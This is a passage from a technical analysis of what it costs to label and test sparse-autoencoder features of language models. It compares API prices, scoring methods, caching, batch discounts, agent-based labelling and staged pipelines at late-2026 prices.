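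The rates also weaken the case for fine-tuning, because OpenAI charges twice as much for the tuned model as for the ordinary one. As estimated earlier, 25 labels from the tuned model may be as good as 50 to 75 from the untuned one. Including scoring, those 25 cost about 2.3 cents, compared with 2.9 to 4.3 cents for the untuned labels. Writing and scoring the 200,000 candidates for the training data would cost about $115, and the fine-tuning itself about $27 at OpenAI's listed price. Fine-tuning pays for itself after roughly 3,500 to 12,500 neurons, later than a count of candidates alone suggests. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, so a new project would have to tune an open model.

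### The $200 figure

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at $200, but their table of scoring costs implies a higher figure. The table lists 100,000 fuzzing tests, each with about 19,850 tokens, at $676, or $0.34 per million tokens. The other rows for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, imply almost the same rate. At that rate, with forty 32-token passages (1,280 tokens) per feature, the passages alone would cost about $435 for a million features.

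With delimiters and activation strengths, 40 passages take about 2,100 tokens, and instructions and worked examples add around 400 to each prompt. At $0.34 per million tokens, a million labels would cost about $860.

The $200 figure may be based on an older, shorter prompt. In July 2024, EleutherAI measured 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label, and calculated that a million labels would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini or $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only 566 of those input tokens were specific to the feature, but 40 passages of 32 tokens would need 1,280.

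### Testing costs more than writing

The same table of scoring costs shows that a careful test is several times as expensive as a label. These are the costs of testing 100,000 labels on 100 passages each:

| Score | Input tokens per label | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
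| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scores cost only about $50 per 100,000 labels, because a small encoder reads each passage once. Writing 100,000 labels would cost about $86 at the same Llama price, so testing a label by detection costs nearly seven times as much as writing it. The ablations by Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per label, which doubles the difference.

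EleutherAI's 2024 figure of $125 per million features for detection or fuzzing looks far lower because it covers only one five-passage call per feature, and a test on 100 passages needs 20 such calls. Time can be as much of a constraint as money. On one workstation GPU, generating a label took 3.1 seconds and a five-passage call took 4.3. If that GPU handled one request at a time, generating a million labels would take 36 days, and testing each on 100 passages would take 2.7 years.

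Scoring labels costs much less with a model trained for the job. The fine-tuned simulator that Choi and colleagues used cost about $23 per 100,000 labels when each label was scored on 25 passages, or $90 with 100 passages. That is a fortieth of the price of prompted simulation with Llama 70B, even though their passages were about three times as long. Without the fine-tuned simulator, most groups could not have afforded to pick the best of 25 candidate labels for every neuron.

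### The pass over the corpus

A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations per token. Running Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens therefore takes about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or half an hour on an A100 GPU at a third of its peak speed. Choi and colleagues paid about $1.79 per GPU-hour, so at that price the run would cost less than a dollar. Running the encoders of all 126 SAEs that have 131,072 features as well would bring the total to about four hours, or $7. A corpus 14 times as large, enough to find passages for features active once in a million tokens, would still cost under $100. These estimates leave out storage and engineering, but the cost of computation is a poor reason to use a small corpus.

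When there are many features to label, searching a corpus can require processing fewer tokens than probing with templates. The DAFI agent that Liu and colleagues built can probe features by putting vocabulary tokens into short templates. The first scan processes 0.51 million tokens and serves every feature, and later scans average about 83,000 tokens per feature. A single pass over Neuronpedia's corpus processes 4.72 million tokens and also serves every feature, so it processes fewer tokens in total beyond about 50 features. For one feature, probing saves 87% of the tokens, but on a model as small as Gemma 2 2B that is only a few minutes of GPU time.

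### One plan at late-2026 prices

Language model prices change faster than labelling methods. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest current model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. By late 2026, OpenAI listed its successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output.

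Labelling a million features with the 2,500-token prompt described above and 30 tokens of output per feature would have cost about $2,700 with GPT-5.6 Luna before the July price cut and $536 after it. The same job costs $265 with GPT-6 Luna. The next table changes one design choice at a time. All its prices are for a million features and exclude testing.

| Change to the plan | Term that moves | Cost |
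|---|---|---|
| None | | $265 |
| 10 passages instead of 40 | $T_{in}$ | $108 |
| Delimiters without strengths | $T_{in}$ | $195 |
| One token per line, as in 2023 | $T_{in}$ | $565 |
| Five inactive passages added | $T_{in}$ | $281 |
| 300 tokens of reasoning first | $T_{out}$ | $415 |
| 25 labels per feature | $k$ | $6,600 |
| GPT-6 Sol, the mid-range model | $p_{in}$, $p_{out}$ | $5,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the largest model | $p_{in}$, $p_{out}$ | $26,500 |

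Choices about passages and formatting change the cost by a few hundred dollars at most, so at this scale a group can make them on quality alone. The number of labels and the choice of model affect the cost far more. Twenty labels from GPT-6 Luna cost roughly as much as one from GPT-6 Sol, although choosing the best of the 20 requires a test. Reasoning could also cost more than the table shows, because a model trained to reason may write thousands of tokens before a 30-token label.

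A fuzzing test on 100 passages per label would add $2,085 with GPT-6 Luna, and a detection test would add $1,820. Labelling each of the 16.5 million features that *Gemma Scope* provides for Gemma 2 9B would cost about $4,400, and running a fuzzing test on every label would cost about $34,000.

### Caching and batch discounts

Many calls begin with the same text. With prompt caching, a provider stores its processing of that text and charges less when a later call repeats it. For GPT-6 Luna, cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the normal rate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, so caching saves money from the second use.

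Caching saves more on testing labels than on writing them. Only about 400 of the 2,500 tokens in the labelling prompt are the same for every feature, so caching would cut the $265 cost of writing labels by about 14%. In a detection test, about 70% of the input is repeated instructions and examples, and caching could reduce the cost from $1,820 to $750. However, the repeated text is only about 600 tokens per call, which may be too short for a provider to cache. Putting 20 passages in each call instead of five would reduce the cost to about $930 without caching, but might make the scorer less accurate.

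Best-of-k sampling involves a trade-off between cost and variety. If all 25 calls for a feature used the same prompt, the first would be billed at 1.25 times the normal input rate and the rest at a tenth of it, so together they would cost as much as 3.65 prompts at the normal rate instead of 25. Choi and colleagues drew new passages for every call to make the candidates differ, which rules out most of this saving. A compromise would be to keep the same passages at the start of the prompt and vary only the worked example at the end.

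Labels are seldom urgent, so a group can also save money by accepting slower processing. OpenAI's batch service halves the standard price, and at its current batch rates the calls in Transluce's bill would have cost about $8,000. A newer price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, lists discounts for background requests on models including GPT-6 Luna: 30% with a two-hour completion window and 40% with an eight-hour window. The larger discount would reduce the cost of the million labels from $265 to $159.

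Agents gain less from slow processing, because each step needs the result of the one before. Twenty steps with an eight-hour wait at each could take nearly a week. Caching suits agents better, since they usually resend the whole transcript at every step. If a transcript grows steadily to $L$ tokens over $n$ steps, the agent sends about $nL/2$ tokens in total. For 20 steps and 60,000 tokens, that is 600,000 tokens, and caching would cut the input cost by nearly 80%.

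### Agents at scale

Labelling a million features with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Labelling all the *Gemma Scope* features of Gemma 2 9B would cost $6 million to $28 million. A person would be even slower, taking 60,000 hours to label a million features at the 3.6 minutes per neuron that the expert in Transluce's comparison needed.

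Other agents would probably have similar total costs, judging by their token counts. DAFI uses about 0.76 million tokens per feature and *SAGE* about 0.80 million. The general-purpose agent Claude Code used 3.1 million on the same task with a limited budget and 13.3 million without one. Even if every token were input, DAFI would cost $76,000 per million features at GPT-6 Luna's price and $1.5 million at GPT-6 Sol's. Notes from earlier features cut DAFI's token use on a second model by only 15%.

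For the $0.39 that an agent costs per feature, GPT-6 Sol could write about 50 labels and GPT-6 Luna could test each on 100 passages. A fair comparison should therefore compare the agent's label with the best of those 50, and the agent is worth its cost only if its label is better.

### When a vector-reading explainer pays off

An explainer that reads a feature's decoder direction has a fixed cost for training and then a very low cost per label. If $F$ is the fixed cost, and $c_{text}$ and $c_{vec}$ are the costs per label of reading passages and reading vectors, training pays off after

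$$N^{*} = \frac{F}{c_{text} - c_{vec}}$$

features. Meng and colleagues trained their largest explainer, with 27 billion parameters, in about two hours on four A100s. At Transluce's GPU price, that is $14. The explainer reads a prompt of roughly 50 tokens and writes at most 15, so a million labels should take around 10 GPU-hours, or about $20. Passage-based labels from GPT-6 Luna cost $265 per million. If suitable training labels already exist, the explainer pays off after about 60,000 features, less than a quarter of one SAE with 262,000.

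Generating training labels from scratch raises the fixed cost. To get 48,000 good training pairs, a group may have to label a whole SAE, for about $70, and filter the labels with a language model, for perhaps $55. The break-even point then rises to about 570,000 further features, or more than two SAEs of the same width. With 12,000 pairs, which gave slightly worse results, the break-even point would be about 140,000 features.

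*SAEExplainer* needs no filtering, but its two rounds of preference training, with six candidates per feature and four texts per candidate, require 240,000 to 480,000 short texts. The paper doesn't report their cost, but GPT-5.4 mini could write them for roughly $50 to $90.

These break-even points assume labels of equal quality, and they change as prices fall. The $14 of training would have paid off after about 5,000 features, instead of 60,000, at GPT-5.6 Luna's price before July 2026. The savings are also small, at about $245 per million labels. An explainer that reads vectors doesn't reduce the cost of testing, which is several times larger, and testing still requires passages. The main reason to choose such an explainer should therefore be what it can label, such as features with too few passages, rather than the savings.

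### Spending in stages

An agent can cost more than a thousand times as much as a single label. In 2024, EleutherAI proposed giving every feature a cheap label and using agents only for the difficult ones. The next table shows one such plan for a million features, using late-2026 prices and the agent costs that Parkhamchuk and Payne reported.

| Step | Features | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One label from GPT-6 Luna | 1,000,000 | $265 |
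| Fuzzing test on 20 passages | 1,000,000 | $417 |
| Second test of the lowest fifth, on 100 new passages | 200,000 | $417 |
| New label from GPT-6 Sol for the lowest tenth | 100,000 | $530 |
| Test of the new labels on 100 passages | 100,000 | $209 |
| Agent for the worst 1% | 10,000 | $3,900 to $17,000 |

The steps before the agent cost about $1,840 in total, less than a fuzzing test of all the labels on 100 passages. The agent handles only one feature in a hundred but costs two to nine times as much as all the other steps together, so the main budget decision is what share of features to send to it.

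Testing twice saves money because a short first test is enough to clear most features. Scores on 20 passages have a standard error of about 0.10, while true scores vary by about 0.14 between features. If the errors and true scores both follow bell curves, the lowest fifth on the short test should still include about 80% of the features whose true scores are in the lowest tenth. The second test then removes many of the features that were in the lowest fifth only by chance. It has to use new passages because reusing the first 20 would repeat the same errors.

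Some features can be labelled without a language model. EleutherAI's program finds features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It selects features for which 20 or fewer distinct tokens account for the top 80% of activations, then puts each token among 19 random ones and checks whether the feature is still active. A list of the tokens is an adequate label. These features are common in early layers, and removing them keeps an agent from investigating patterns that a simple program can find.

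#### When the score picks the wrong features

A staged plan relies on individual scores, which are much less stable than averages. Even perfectly repeatable scores would lead to mistakes, because they only partly agree with human judgement. Fuzzing scores correlate with human ratings at 0.69 and embedding scores at 0.32. If scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution, 46% of the labels in the lowest tenth by fuzzing score would also be in the lowest tenth by human rating. The share would be 23% for embedding scores and 10% for labels chosen at random.

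Fuzzing gives a better score than embedding, but whether it is worth the higher price depends on the cost of the next step. For 100,000 features, fuzzing costs about $208 with GPT-6 Luna and embedding about $52. If an agent then examines the lowest-scoring tenth at $0.39 per feature, the total cost per bad label reached is about $0.90 with fuzzing and $1.75 with embedding. If GPT-6 Sol instead writes one new label for each of those features, the total is about 6 cents with fuzzing and 5 cents with embedding. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to roughly separate good labels from bad, which makes sense only if the repair that follows is cheap.

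Some of the mistakes are systematic, so using more passages won't fix them. In the earlier "so far" example, a staged pipeline would accept the one-shot label and send the more complete human label for repair. If it kept whichever label scored higher, it could also pay for an agent run that finds the complete label, then discard that label. The pipeline can also miss inadequate labels for features that mainly affect the output, because a label that describes only the input can score too well to be flagged.

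Many low scores also belong to features that no label can describe. In the study by Kim and colleagues, noisy features outnumbered those with a missed pattern by at least five to one. Before paying for an agent, a pipeline could run Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, which needs no label, on low-scoring features. Ten rounds of about 400 tokens each would cost roughly $40 per 100,000 features with GPT-6 Luna. If the judge does no better than chance on a feature, the pipeline could mark it as having no clear pattern.

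Disagreement between two cheap labels for the same feature could serve as a second warning sign. EleutherAI suggested comparing passage-based labels with labels that a model writes from the feature's vector, and sending features whose labels conflict to agents. This could catch bad labels for output features even when those labels score well, because the vector carries information about the output that the passages lack. Nobody seems to have measured how many bad labels this check would find, and it would miss mistakes that both methods make.

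The group could also audit the procedure by having the agent or an expert examine 500 randomly chosen features that passed every test. It could then estimate the share of bad labels among all the features that passed to within about four percentage points. The audit would cost $195 to $850 if the agent did it.
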